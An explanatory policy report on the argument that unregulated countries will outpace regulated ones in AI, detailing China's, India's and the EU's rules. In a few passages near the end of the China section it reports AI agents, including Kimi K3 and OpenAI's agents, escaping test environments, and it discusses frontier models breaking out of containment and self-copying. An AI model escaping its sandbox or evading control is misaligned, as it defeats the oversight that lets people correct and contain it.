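# Could countries with little AI regulation overtake those that regulate? The race-to-the-bottom argument in AI governance

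## What does the argument claim, and who makes it?

Since governments began to write rules for artificial intelligence in the early 2020s, almost every proposal has met the objection that a country that restrains its own AI developers will lose ground to a country that does not. In the United States, home to most of the leading developers, people who raise this objection nearly always have China in mind. A related worry is that governments that expect others to leave their developers alone may each settle for weaker rules than they want. All of them would then have less protection than if they had set their rules together. Writers on regulation call this a race to the bottom.

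### The argument in its proponents' words

Eric Schmidt, who ran Google and later chaired a US government commission on AI and national security, argued in 2021 that regulation should wait until something bad happens, because otherwise "you're going to slow everybody down". He added, "Trust me, China is not busy stopping things because of regulation." The newsletter Navigating AI Risks, which quotes him, finds the same reasoning in older disputes. Mark Zuckerberg, then chief executive of Facebook, told Congress at a hearing on privacy that American companies needed room to work on facial recognition, or they would fall behind Chinese ones. In April 2023, after an open letter had asked companies to stop developing complex AI systems for six months, Schmidt opposed the pause "because it will simply benefit China" (Fortune, 2023).

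Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, raised the point as a caveat while asking the US Senate for regulation in May 2023. He said one "peril" of regulation was slowing American industry "in such a way that China or somebody else makes faster progress". According to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the hearing, he proposed a new agency that would license powerful models and could take the licence away. By May 2025 his emphasis had changed. Tech Brew (2025) reported that he told senators prior government approval of models would be "disastrous". At the same hearing, according to Fortune (2025), he said the American lead over China was "not a huge amount of time" and asked for regulation that "does not slow us down".

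Ted Cruz, the Republican senator who chaired that hearing, said when he announced it that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European style regulations". *The AI Race Isn't Real*, a Homeland Security News Wire essay that quotes him, opposes the idea but also shows how far it had spread. Chuck Schumer, the leading Democrat in the Senate, warned that "if America falls behind China on AI, we will fall behind everywhere". Industry lobbyists used the race to argue for a ten-year ban on AI laws in US states. The House of Representatives passed the ban in May 2025, but it never became law.

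Vice President J.D. Vance made the argument abroad in February 2025, telling a summit in Paris that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the legal scholar Abiri (2025) cites that speech alongside a submission OpenAI made to the US government a month later, which described "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". Most proponents don't give a date. The year 2030 comes from China's 2017 plan, which set it as the target for becoming a major centre of AI innovation. Cruz also used it in opening his hearing, PBS reported.

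President Donald Trump made the argument repeatedly in September 2026, after the head of the AI company Anthropic called for slower development. On 13 September he told reporters, "We're leading China in AI," and said he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI, wins". WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) reports those remarks and also quotes Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, who made the argument more explicitly, saying that if Congress rushed to regulate, "we will lose the race to China". On 22 September Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that he would not "stifle growth" of the technology, and he called proposals for international oversight a "globalist scheme" (Roytburg, 2026, *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*). He did not reject every form of control, however, and the conservative site RedState's *Trump* (2026) quotes him telling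 the same audience that "we have to be careful" and that the Department of Justice would watch the technology closely. On 13 September he had also acknowledged a need for some regulation without giving specifics, according to an Associated Press report in Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026).

India comes up much less often. Opponents of regulation sometimes list it beside China, but it is hard to find a named politician or executive who predicts that an unregulated India will overtake a cautious United States. Policy Circle's *India could lead a third way in AI governance* comes close. It places "countries such as China, US and India" in an AI arms race, but the same passage goes on to favour shared global rules. Kapoor and Saad, writing about India's prospects, say that observers hail China as a potential rival to the United States, while India stands at "strange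 crossroads". Kumari (2026), in the Indian newspaper article *AI slow down*, likewise treats the race as one between only the United States and China.

Bar and Bench's *Between Brussels and Washington, can India script its own AI destiny?* describes India's reputation as a "soft-touch jurisdiction" that draws foreign companies keen to avoid European paperwork. This is a claim about regulatory arbitrage, in which companies arrange their activities so that weaker rules apply to them, and it could be true even if India were far from leading in AI. Inside India, people use the competitive argument as a reason for India itself to hold back on regulation. Jain (2026), in *India's AI Moment*, finds it understandable that a country "determined not to miss the next technological wave" should hesitate over heavy legislation.

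### Models, weights and compute

These speakers mostly want to lead in general-purpose AI models. Such a model is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called parameters or weights. Developers set these numbers through training, in which computers process huge amounts of text and other data and gradually adjust the weights until the model predicts or performs well. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given date, so a model can lose that status within a year.

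Most American frontier developers keep their weights private and sell access over the internet. Mint's *America versus China* compares this to a tollbooth. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can download, run and adapt the model. Chinese examples include DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and Moonshot's Kimi. The difference is large for regulators because a government can order a company to switch off an online service but cannot recall copies that people around the world have already downloaded.

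Compute, the computing power that developers use to train and run models, depends mainly on how many advanced chips they have and how good those chips are. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* notes that each step up in capability multiplies the compute needed. As an illustration, if each step needed ten times as much compute as the last, two steps would need a hundred times as much. This is why chips come up so often in an argument about regulation.

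### The steps of the argument

Proponents rarely set out their reasoning in full. Put in order, it runs:

1. Rival states do not regulate their AI developers, or do so too lightly to slow them.
2. Rules slow the developers who must follow them, by an amount that matters.
3. The rivals therefore catch up with the cautious state, or overtake it, within a few years.
4. The cautious state must then loosen its rules or lose its influence over the technology.

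Different speakers emphasize different steps of the argument. Schmidt's remark about China "not busy stopping things" is mostly about what rivals do, while Altman's caveat in 2023 was about the burden of rules at home. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, came close to stating the last step after Vance's speech in Paris. According to ORF America's *The Case for Deregulating AI*, he called the speech a wake-up call for Europe to consider regulatory reform or risk being left behind, and feared that there might be nothing left to regulate.

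The claim that a country will lose its lead if regulation slows its developers rests on two further assumptions, which usually go unstated. The first is that the lead is small enough to lose this way. Navigating AI Risks treats the size of the lead as separate from the burden of regulation, since a state that is far ahead can adopt rules that would put a state barely in front at risk of being overtaken. The second is that the follower's pace doesn't depend on the leader's. ChinaTalk describes a "common intuition" that if the United States slowed down, China would carry on "at more-or-less the same rate" until it took the lead.

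Whether and when the follower overtakes the leader depends heavily on these assumptions. Suppose the leader is six months ahead, and the follower advances at the pace the leader used to keep. If rules permanently cut the leader's pace by a tenth, the lead lasts five years. If they cut it by a sixth, the lead lasts three years, and if they cut it by half, one year. A lead of *L* months lasts *L*/*s* months when rules remove a fraction *s* of the leader's speed. A fixed delay shortens the lead only once. If every new model has to wait two months for safety tests while work on its successor continues, the gap between the two countries' released models shrinks from six months to four and stays there. Overtaking "within a few years" therefore requires either a lasting and fairly large cut in pace or a delay longer than the lead.

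Among critics, Nonzero's *Fear not the Chinese bots* calls this the "Because China" argument, and Abiri calls it the "Regulation Sacrifice." Abiri says that a state expecting to gain by dropping its rules must believe that its lead will last, that oversight greatly slows innovation, and that racing without safeguards makes the country more secure on balance. He rejects all three beliefs. The last has no counterpart in the four steps above. Someone could accept that regulation would make a country lose its lead and still think that a lead won without safeguards isn't worth having.

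### Two claims that often travel together

The claim that unregulated countries will overtake regulated ones is about speed, while the race-to-the-bottom claim is about how governments respond to one another, and either can be true without the other.

A country could require long safety trials, fall behind a neighbour that does not, and keep the trials anyway because its voters think they are worth falling behind for. The neighbour would have overtaken it without either government weakening its rules. By contrast, two equally advanced countries could each scrap a testing requirement because each expects the other to do so. Fear of falling behind would then leave both with less testing than they wanted, even though neither had gained on the other. Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible* reports that the usual case against a pause in AI development is that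 the United States and China are each too afraid of falling behind the other for a pause to last.

The phrase "race to the bottom" is also used for competition between companies, which can cut corners on safety to beat each other to market even if no law changes. In May 2023 Schmidt said he wanted the main players to agree that "we will not have a race to the bottom". Fortune's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt tells government to leave A.I. regulation* (2023) shows that he meant companies and offered their agreement as an alternative to government rules.

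### What counts as catching up

When Cruz asked Altman in 2025 how close China was, Altman compared models and said he thought the American ones were the best in the world. In this sense of the race, which is the most common, a country catches up when its best model can do what the leader's best model can do. Analysts usually express the capability gap in months.

Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, defined winning differently at the same hearing. In remarks published by Tech Policy Press, he said the main thing that would decide the winner was "whose technology is most broadly adopted in the rest of the world". Adoption at home matters as well. Navigating AI Risks points out that a lead in research does not guarantee long-term success, because a country also needs enough skilled engineers to put new systems to work across its economy. A country could trail the leader in developing the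 most advanced models for years and still get more out of AI if its firms adopted slightly older models faster. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* treats this contest over applications, the products companies build on top of models, as separate from the contest over the models.

The race can also be military. Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, has said of military AI that "speed wins", and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment is how far an AI system does what people intend. In a military race, even a short lead might be decisive. Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* gives nuclear weapons as the main precedent. America's enemies had them soon afterwards, but a brief monopoly was enough to end the Second World War. The essay also notes that nobody makes American car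 policy to win a "car race" with China. Speakers often don't specify which of these contests they mean, although the importance of a few months' lead depends heavily on it.

### What the rules apply to

"Regulation" is just as vague, since a rule can apply to developing a model, releasing it, or using it. The Senate hearing of May 2023 produced a proposal of each kind. The licence Altman proposed would have covered development. He suggested that a compute threshold would be the easiest way to decide who needed one, though he would have preferred a threshold based on what a model can do, such as helping to create new biological agents. For release, he wanted models to pass specific safety tests before deployment, and Gary Marcus, a professor who testified beside him, compared such a review to the one American drugs go through before they reach the market. Christina Montgomery of IBM argued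 for regulating uses of AI rather than the underlying technology, with stricter duties where the stakes are high, as in elections.

These rules affect a race in different ways. A cap on training compute directly slows progress at the frontier. A rule that delays release does not necessarily do so, because, as ChinaTalk notes, laboratories can keep building more capable models while they hold a finished one back for testing. A limit on using AI to screen job applicants does not affect training, release or military use, but it could slow adoption across the economy, which Smith thought was the decisive contest.

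Some of the laws under debate in the United States are also much milder than a licence. According to Astral Codex Ten, the two most discussed state bills, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, would both mainly require the largest developers to disclose what they have and have not banned their models from doing, to write and publish a safety policy, and not to punish employees who report breaches of it. A politician who warns that regulation will make the United States lose the AI race to China could mean a duty to publish a safety policy or a government veto over new models.

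## How heavily does China regulate AI?

When Eric Schmidt said in 2021 that China was "not busy stopping things because of regulation", its government was just starting to regulate AI in earnest. By June 2026 it had issued more than half a dozen binding national regulations, according to Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. In *Trump’s AI Order Won’t Stymie U.S. Competition with China* (2026), he calls them the most extensive and burdensome in the world. The lead regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, also polices online speech, and most of its AI rules are content rules, which govern what a system may output.

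### Before a chatbot goes public

In Sheehan's judgement, the regulation that has mattered most is the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). Seven Chinese central government ministries and agencies issued it jointly in July 2023, eight months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and it took effect that August. It requires anyone offering the public a service with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to carry out a security assessment and file details of the algorithm with the regulator. In practice, this covers general chatbots.

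Technical standards set out what the assessment involves. The current standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), took effect on 1 November 2025 and is based on a technical document from February 2024. Alibaba, Huawei, Baidu and DeepSeek helped draft the standard.

Before collecting training data from a website or other source, a company checks a random sample, and if more than 5 percent contains "illegal and unhealthy" information, it must not use that source. After collection it samples again, with the same limit. It then filters the remaining data using keyword lists, automatic classifiers and human readers. Under the standard's suggested check of the filtered data, people review at least 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images, and at least 96 percent must be clean. The company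 also needs records of where its data came from and consent for any personal information. If it uses foreign data, it must also include a reasonable share of domestic data.

The company then tests the model using a bank of at least 2,000 questions, refreshed every month, that covers 31 listed risks. Eight of these concern "socialist core values", including incitement to subvert state power and harm to the national image, and nine concern discrimination. The bank must include at least 50 questions on each of these 17 risks and at least 20 on each of the others, such as leaking trade secrets or defaming someone. The model passes if at least 90 percent of its sampled answers show none of the 31 risks.

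A model could do well on that test by refusing to discuss anything political. The standard therefore adds two smaller banks of at least 500 questions each, one of questions the model should refuse and one of questions it should answer. The second bank must cover China's political system, history, culture and "heroic martyrs".

The company then files and waits for regulators to decide whether it can launch. When the system was new, Sheehan writes, some companies waited several months, and others looked at the requirements and moved into industrial uses of AI instead. After launch, a provider that finds illegal output has to stop it, correct the model by retraining or other means, and report the matter. Inspectors can demand an explanation of the training data and the algorithm, and in serious cases regulators can suspend the service. Although the process is formally an assessment and a filing,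 in practice it is closer to the prior government approval that Sam Altman called "disastrous" in 2025 than to anything in the California and New York bills.

The standard is formally only recommended, but regulators use it when they handle filings. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated it, says it is unclear how far anyone can enforce the stricter parts, because Chinese companies compete fiercely and update their models often.

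The measures have a large exemption for companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. Han Kun (2023), a Chinese law firm, interprets this as exempting research and internal applications. So a laboratory can train a model of any size and use it in its own research without filing anything under these measures. A manufacturer can also use one in its factories, and a company can offer one only to foreign customers. The exemption helps less if a company plans a public launch, because it has to screen the data before training.

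The first draft, from April 2023, was stricter. It would have required every source of training data to comply with the government's information controls and reflect "core socialist values". Early Chinese models drew on open models such as Meta's Llama, whose training data included Reddit and Wikipedia. The requirement would have set Chinese companies back by months, according to The New York Times' *Move Fast, but Obey the Rules*. The final rules require lawful sources and "effective measures" to improve data quality, and the later standard allows some forbidden material in each source.

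### The other rules, from 2022 to 2026

Rules on recommendation algorithms came first and have applied since 1 March 2022 to video feeds, search rankings, online shops and similar services. According to the lawyers 解, 任 and 周 in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026), influential services must register their algorithms and undergo a security assessment. Users must be able to switch personalisation off, and sellers may not use customers' habits to charge them unreasonably different prices. Rules on "deep synthesis", the official term for deepfakes and other synthetic media, followed on 10 January 2023. They extended the registration requirement to companies that supply the technology as well as those that run the service.

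A broader labelling duty took effect on 1 September 2025. Providers must put a visible notice on AI-made content and a hidden marker in the file's metadata, and platforms that spread the content must check for the marker. According to a review of Chinese AI governance on the legal site Mondaq, a provider may give a user a copy without the visible notice, for example of an advertising poster, if the user accepts the duty to label it. The provider must then keep a log for at least six months.

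In October 2025 China amended its Cybersecurity Law to include an article on AI. The article commits the state to supporting AI research, improving ethical guidelines and strengthening the monitoring of risks. In *AI Safety in China #23*, Concordia AI, a safety research group based in Beijing and Singapore, treats the article mainly as a policy signal and finds no new binding obligations for developers.

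In spring 2026, ten government departments issued trial rules on ethics review, which apply more directly to AI research. Organisations whose AI work may pose ethical risks must set up ethics committees to review it, and outside experts must re-review some high-risk projects. The August 2025 draft listed these projects as research on highly autonomous decision-making systems, systems that steer public opinion, and systems that merge humans with machines.

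The newest binding rules apply to chatbots that simulate a personality and offer continuing emotional interaction. The Cyberspace Administration published a draft on 27 December 2025 and issued the final version with four other agencies on 10 April 2026. The rules took effect on 15 July. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), providers must assess safety and report to the provincial regulator before launch, and again on reaching a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active ones. They must also remind users who show signs of dependence that the companion is artificial, and intervene when someone appears suicidal. Customer service bots, work assistants and educational tools are exempt.

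The final rules are stricter on children than the draft, which allowed emotional companionship for minors with a guardian's explicit consent, according to Picozza (2026) in *China's Draft Regulations On Human-Like AI*. The final rules ban virtual partners and virtual family members for all minors, even with a guardian's consent. Fines are at most 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), even where someone has been harmed, so the main threat to a large company is an order to suspend its service. Regulators have also consulted on draft rules for "digital virtual humans", according to the lawyers 段, 王 and colleagues (2026) in *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*.

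In May 2026 the Cyberspace Administration and two other bodies issued guidance on AI agents, systems that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. Much of it promotes the use of agents, and Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) reports 19 recommended uses, from scientific research to public services. The guidance also names "operational loss of control" as a security risk, calls on developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents, and leaves final decisions with the user. A mandatory national standard on agent safety is in preparation, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

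### The draft export controls of October 2026

On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries proposed controls on the export of 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI. A Chinese company would need a licence to transfer the core technology of a large model abroad, including its weights and source code, if the model met any one of three tests:

- its developer used at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of computing, to train it;
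- it has at least two trillion parameters;
- it ranks in the world's top ten on a recognised measure, which could be overall performance, volume of use, safety or training efficiency.

ChinaTalk (2026) identified which models would meet these tests. As of 20 October, no released Chinese model had reached the compute threshold, and the largest was at about a fifth of it. Four had more than two trillion parameters, including Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max. The ranking test is the broadest and vaguest, because the draft doesn't name a ranking body and a single top-ten place on a narrow measure might be enough to meet it.

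The draft bans the export of some systems outright. According to Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, these include AI with high success rates at writing and running malicious code, escaping the closed environments where developers test it, or copying itself.

The draft exempts technology already in the public domain. Open-source releases of restricted technology would get an "automatic licence", and foreigners could still use Chinese models through apps and online interfaces. One part has been binding since 16 October and requires exporters to register any transfer of the listed technologies in advance.

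The commerce ministry said it wanted to prevent misuse and "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). The Indian Express' *China’s AI export order is a switch, not a wall* argues that leverage explains the design better than safety does. The list includes chip designs and computing clusters, which carry no obvious risk of misuse, and is packaged with solar technology. Foreign customers would also stay dependent on Chinese providers, since online access remains open while the transfer of weights needs permission. The ban on exporting hacking systems does fit the safety explanation, but the draft would not stop a Chinese company from building such a system or using it in China.

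### Sheehan's argument

Sheehan wrote his commentary in June 2026, just after President Trump signed an order inviting AI companies to let the government test powerful models before release. Trump had cancelled an earlier version because he did not want to endanger the American lead over China. Sheehan answered that China had regulated AI more heavily than anyone else for four years and had "largely caught up" in that time.

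He writes that when the generative AI measures took effect in 2023, China's best models were far behind and seemed likely to fall further back. Chinese companies then produced models that rivalled American ones in ability and were more efficient, and in early 2025 DeepSeek's success cut the value of American technology shares by hundreds of billions of dollars. American companies have since regained some of their advantage, he adds, which he attributes to money and computing power.

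He says China's regulation "didn't cause it to catch up" and that Washington should not copy it. He thinks policy of any kind matters much less than capital, talent and compute. He argues that China wrote its rules in a way that kept their burden bearable. It passed narrow regulations one at a time, left the details to standards that companies helped to draft, and gave officials years of practice dealing with developers. On his account, enforcement became quicker and more reasonable as the officials learned.

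This is good evidence against the simple form of the race argument, that a country that regulates AI heavily cannot keep up. We can learn much less from it about how much the rules held China back. China might have caught up sooner without them, and Sheehan's own account includes months of waiting and companies that gave up on generative AI. From one country's history, we can't tell whether the rules held China back only a little, or held it back more but were outweighed by its other strengths.

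### What the rules leave alone

A stronger objection to Sheehan is that China's rules are the wrong kind for his comparison. They govern what a chatbot says and when it may launch. Americans who fear losing the race may be thinking of rules that would slow the training of new models or require proof that a model is not catastrophically dangerous. China's experience with censorship is a poor guide to the effects of such rules.

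The text of the standard supports this. None of its 31 risks covers help with building biological or chemical weapons, or a system acting outside human control. The nearest are the promotion of terrorism and a general item on endangering national security. A company could comply fully without asking its model how to make a pathogen. The advocacy group Human Rights in China likewise reports in HRIC (2026) that the country's technical standards increasingly treat departures from the Communist Party's approved narratives as a security risk.

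Alvin Wang Graylin of the Asia Society found support for this when he interviewed developers and people close to the regulators at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. His contribution to Graylin, Triolo and colleagues' *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* describes authorities who still understand "safety" mainly as controlling information, and laboratories that treat it as compliance. Loss of control over AI was largely absent from the laboratories' priorities. Yet the same developers already found the existing rules burdensome, which supports Sheehan's point that content rules are a real burden.

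China's rules do affect training, so the objection goes too far if it means that training is entirely unregulated. Developers screen data before training, the standard makes the safety of a model's output one of the main measures of quality during training, and ethics review can apply to research projects. But no Chinese rule caps the compute a developer may use or requires permission to start a training run.

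How much this weakens Sheehan's case depends on the American rule in question. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act would not restrict training either. They mainly require disclosure and a published safety policy. Chinese companies caught up while screening their data and waiting months for approval, so the United States has little reason to think these requirements would make it lose its lead. But China offers no precedent for requiring a licence to train or limiting compute.

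### Catastrophic risks

Chinese policy on catastrophic risks is mostly guidance. The main document, the AI Safety Governance Framework, comes from TC260, a standards committee under the Cyberspace Administration. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes TC260 as China's most influential AI standards body.

The language of TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework has grown more pointed with each edition. The 2024 edition said it could not be ruled out that a future AI would acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. The 2025 edition added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and a principle of "preventing loss of control", as NDTV's *How China Is Tackling The Threat Of AI Escaping Human Control* recounts. The preface to *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, published in September 2026, says AI is already beginning to speed up its own improvement and calls for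 vigilance about whether its development will outrun human control. An appendix sets out how to manage the risks of agents. Version 3.0 also names promoting innovation as the first priority, and companies have no legal duty to follow the framework.

In July 2026 President Xi Jinping told the Shanghai conference that AI should "always remain under human control". On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior official at the Cyberspace Administration, called for particular vigilance over frontier models that break out of test environments and attack real systems. These statements seem to conflict with Graylin's picture of regulators preoccupied with content. Both can be true if leaders' concerns have not yet reached the rules that officials apply day to day, and so far the binding rules have changed little. The mandatory standard on agents would be the clearest sign of a shift. A Foreign Ministry official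 also said in August that China was speeding up research into broader AI legislation.

The Chinese government has the power to restrict the release of open-weight models, so whether it does so is evidence of how worried it is about their security risks. Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* infers from the lack of restrictions that officials did not consider these risks serious enough to justify restrictions. That inference predates the October draft, which would require a licence but grant it automatically. Later in 2026, Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* reported that China might adopt different levels of control for different open models.

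### Enforcement and testing

Regulators enforce the content and registration rules. In July 2024, authorities in Chongqing ordered two websites to stop offering generative AI because they had skipped the security assessment and filing. A national campaign in 2025 first targeted unregistered models, poor screening of training data and missing labels, and then people who used AI for rumours, pornography and impersonation. By June, according to Mondaq, platforms working under the Shanghai regulator had blocked or removed more than 820,000 items, acted against over 1,400 accounts and taken down more than 2,700 AI agents. That month the regulator also summoned the makers of a companion app, Zhumengdao, over vulgar content. Administrative penalties around the country were mainly for failing to control content or failing to register. None of the published cases involved a penalty for neglecting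 a catastrophic risk, which is unsurprising because hardly any binding duties cover such risks.

Unlike Britain and the United States, China did not start out with a government laboratory that tests frontier models. Carnegie Endowment (2025) found in June 2025 that China's counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, mainly represented the country abroad and did not appear set up to test models itself. Other institutions have begun to do such testing. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that in 2026 a major state-backed testing institution extended its safety benchmark to frontier risks and agents.

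Chinese developers' safety practices have lagged well behind their voluntary promises. Seventeen Chinese companies have made safety commitments through an industry alliance, according to China Daily. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (2025) noted that DeepSeek was missing from the second round. AI Frontiers also found that none of the Chinese companies that signed international pledges in Seoul in 2024 had fulfilled them, though companies elsewhere had a patchy record too. The most substantial work came from the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab, which published a plan for managing severe risks along with the results of its own tests.

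Headlines in Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China* (2026), report a staged release of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 in September 2026, followed in October by a new safety department at ByteDance and limits on Kimi's use for cyberattacks. These are early steps by individual companies, and no rule requires competitors to match them.

Test results are mixed. In May, Concordia's monitoring of frontier models found that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control had stalled. By August, its risk indices had risen severalfold. That same month, Kimi K3 got past the barriers in a test environment at the UK AI Security Institute. OpenAI's agents had escaped from their test environment in July. Several developers told Graylin that American chip controls make AI less safe, because a laboratory short of compute will test less thoroughly. They have an interest in saying so,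 but testing a large model does use the same scarce chips as training one.

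## What do India, the European Union, the United States and others require?

India comes closer than China to having no AI guardrails. It has no general AI law and does not check models before launch or require developers to guard against catastrophic harm. But it has had binding rules on AI-made images, sound and video since February 2026, and its government is preparing a broader law.

### India's turn towards a law

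India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology published its AI Governance Guidelines on 5 November 2025. The guidelines are voluntary and have seven principles, the third of which is "Innovation over Restraint". According to the Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), a government summary, this means that "responsible innovation should be prioritised over cautionary restraint", all other things being equal. The committee that drafted the guidelines listed loss of control over AI systems as a severe risk, and it recommended mandatory human oversight in sensitive sectors and a national database of AI incidents. But it thought existing laws could deal with many of the risks, and it left new laws to the last stage of its plan.

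That December, the government likewise told Parliament that India did not yet need a single AI law for all sectors. In January 2026 S. Krishnan, the ministry's most senior civil servant, described India's approach as a "middle path". He said the European Union had legislated "even before AI had started", while the United States was almost laissez-faire. He did not want regulation "to come in too early and throttle innovation" (The Telegraph India, 2026).

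India's first binding rules specific to AI followed within weeks. On 10 February the ministry amended its rules for online platforms and gave companies ten days to comply. The amendments cover sound, images and video that are created or altered by computer and seem real. As Hogan Lovells' *India introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown for illegal content* (2026) explains, a company that offers tools for making such material must label the output prominently and embed permanent metadata that links it to the company's system. It must also try to stop users from making illegal material, such as forged documents or sexual images of people who have not consented. Platforms with more than five million registered users in India must ask people whether their uploads are synthetic and check the answers. When a court or the government orders a platform to remove something, the platform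 now has three hours to comply, down from 36.

These content rules are much narrower than China's. The definition leaves out text, so the labelling duty does not apply to what a chatbot writes. The amendments also do not require anyone to test a model. A platform that knowingly allows violations fails in its duty of due diligence and can lose its usual legal protection from liability for users' posts.

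Other Indian laws affect AI indirectly. The Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 limits how companies may use personal data, including for training models, although it exempts data that people have made public themselves. The maximum fine is 2.5 billion rupees (under $30 million), and companies must comply fully by May 2027. *AI Regulation In India* (Bahukhandi, 2026) also cites sector regulators' requirements, such as the insurance regulator's cybersecurity guidelines, and concludes that India has an "emerging layered framework" rather than a regulatory vacuum.

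By the summer the government had changed its mind about a general law. Ashwini Vaishnaw, the minister in charge, said in June that India might need a new legal framework because its information technology law predated the rapid rise of AI. The Pioneer's *Time has come for separate AI law, says IT Secretary* (2026) quotes Krishnan as saying on 3 July that "probably the time has come to look at a separate legislation". Later that month he told an interviewer that India wanted a "well-calibrated set of rules" that would not stifle innovation, according to IANS's *India working on balanced AI regulatory framework with safeguards, innovation in focus* (2026).

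Pattanaik (2026), in *From Guidelines to Law*, welcomes the change. He objects that nearly all of India's existing AI rules come from one ministry, acting under a statute from 2000 and without a vote in Parliament, so the ministry can drop them as easily as it issues them. In March 2024 it told companies to get government permission before releasing "unreliable" models, then dropped the requirement about two weeks later. His main example of why India needs a law comes from the state of Telangana, where a computer system confused a widow's late husband, a rickshaw puller, with a car owner of a similar name, and officials stopped her subsidised rice. Such errors have little to do with frontier models, so a law against them could be strict without affecting India's place in a race to build the most capable model.

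On 8 October Vaishnaw promised a public consultation paper within a month. Its themes would include safety, deepfakes and a "human-first" approach, according to Rediff's *Government To Release AI Regulation Consultation Paper Within A Month* (2026). Two weeks later he said AI's risks now warranted a law. EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026) notes that he did not explain what prompted the change.

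The month passed without a paper, and officials gave journalists differing accounts of what it would contain. In mid-November, NDTV Profit's *AI Models May Need To Pass Tests Before Launch* cited unnamed sources who said a draft law was in its final stages. They said the government was considering separate safety requirements for the most powerful models and might introduce a bill in Parliament's next budget session, early in 2027. A week later, NDTV's *AI Liability Framework, Safety Institute* reported more modest plans. Officials wanted to use existing laws where possible, fill the gaps, settle who is liable for harm and develop standards for testing. Legislation would be drafted only after the consultation.

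The ministry also seems inclined to leave much of the detail to others. One official told Hindustan Times that the ministry could be "a little tight" in critical sectors such as banking, but that tight rules from the ministry itself would affect everyone (*As it readies AI consultation paper, MeitY weighs sector-specific approach*). In one example of how this might work, the telecoms regulator published draft guidelines on 30 October that would require phone companies to assess an AI system's accuracy, robustness and fairness before using it. Khaitan & Co's *Accountability By Design* (2026) reports that the companies would be accountable even for systems they bought.

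On 25 November Krishnan told ANI that work on the consultation paper was "in the final stages" (*MeitY Secretary Confirms Government AI Regulation Papers Coming Soon*), but the ministry had not published it as of 6 December. An official explained the delay to Hindustan Times by saying that "there are developments all the time" and that the ministry was adding material on advanced models and encryption (*MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed*). Nobody would give a release date. India may require some models to pass safety tests in 2027 or later, but at present no AI-specific rule requires developers there to test a text model, whatever its size, or to tell the government that they are training or releasing it.

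### The European Union

Unlike India, the European Union has a general AI statute, the AI Act. It bans some practices, such as AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities in harmful ways. It also sets duties for high-risk uses, which do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. A separate set of duties, for developers of general-purpose models, matters most to the race-to-the-bottom argument.

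As a rule of thumb, the European Commission, the EU's executive, treats a model as general-purpose if its developer used more than 10²³ floating-point operations to train it and it can generate language, images or video. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists what the developer must then do:

- keep technical documentation, including details of training data, computing resources and energy use, and give it to the regulator on request;
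- tell companies that build products on the model what it can and cannot do;
- adopt a policy for complying with European copyright law;
- publish a summary of the content used in training;
- appoint a representative in the EU, if it is based elsewhere.

Free and open-source models can escape some of these duties, but not the copyright policy or the training summary.

The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", including open-weight ones. The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a hundred times the lower threshold. The Commission can also add a model trained with less compute if it is as capable as the most advanced ones. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will, though it may argue that its model does not pose systemic risk. It must test the model, including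 by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour, and reduce the risks it finds. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

These rules cover catastrophic risks. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control, alongside harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. Developers can comply by following a code of practice, which most of the relevant companies have signed. Under the code, developers should report on a model's risks to the Commission's AI Office before launching it. They do not need the office's approval, whereas they would need approval to launch a public chatbot in China.

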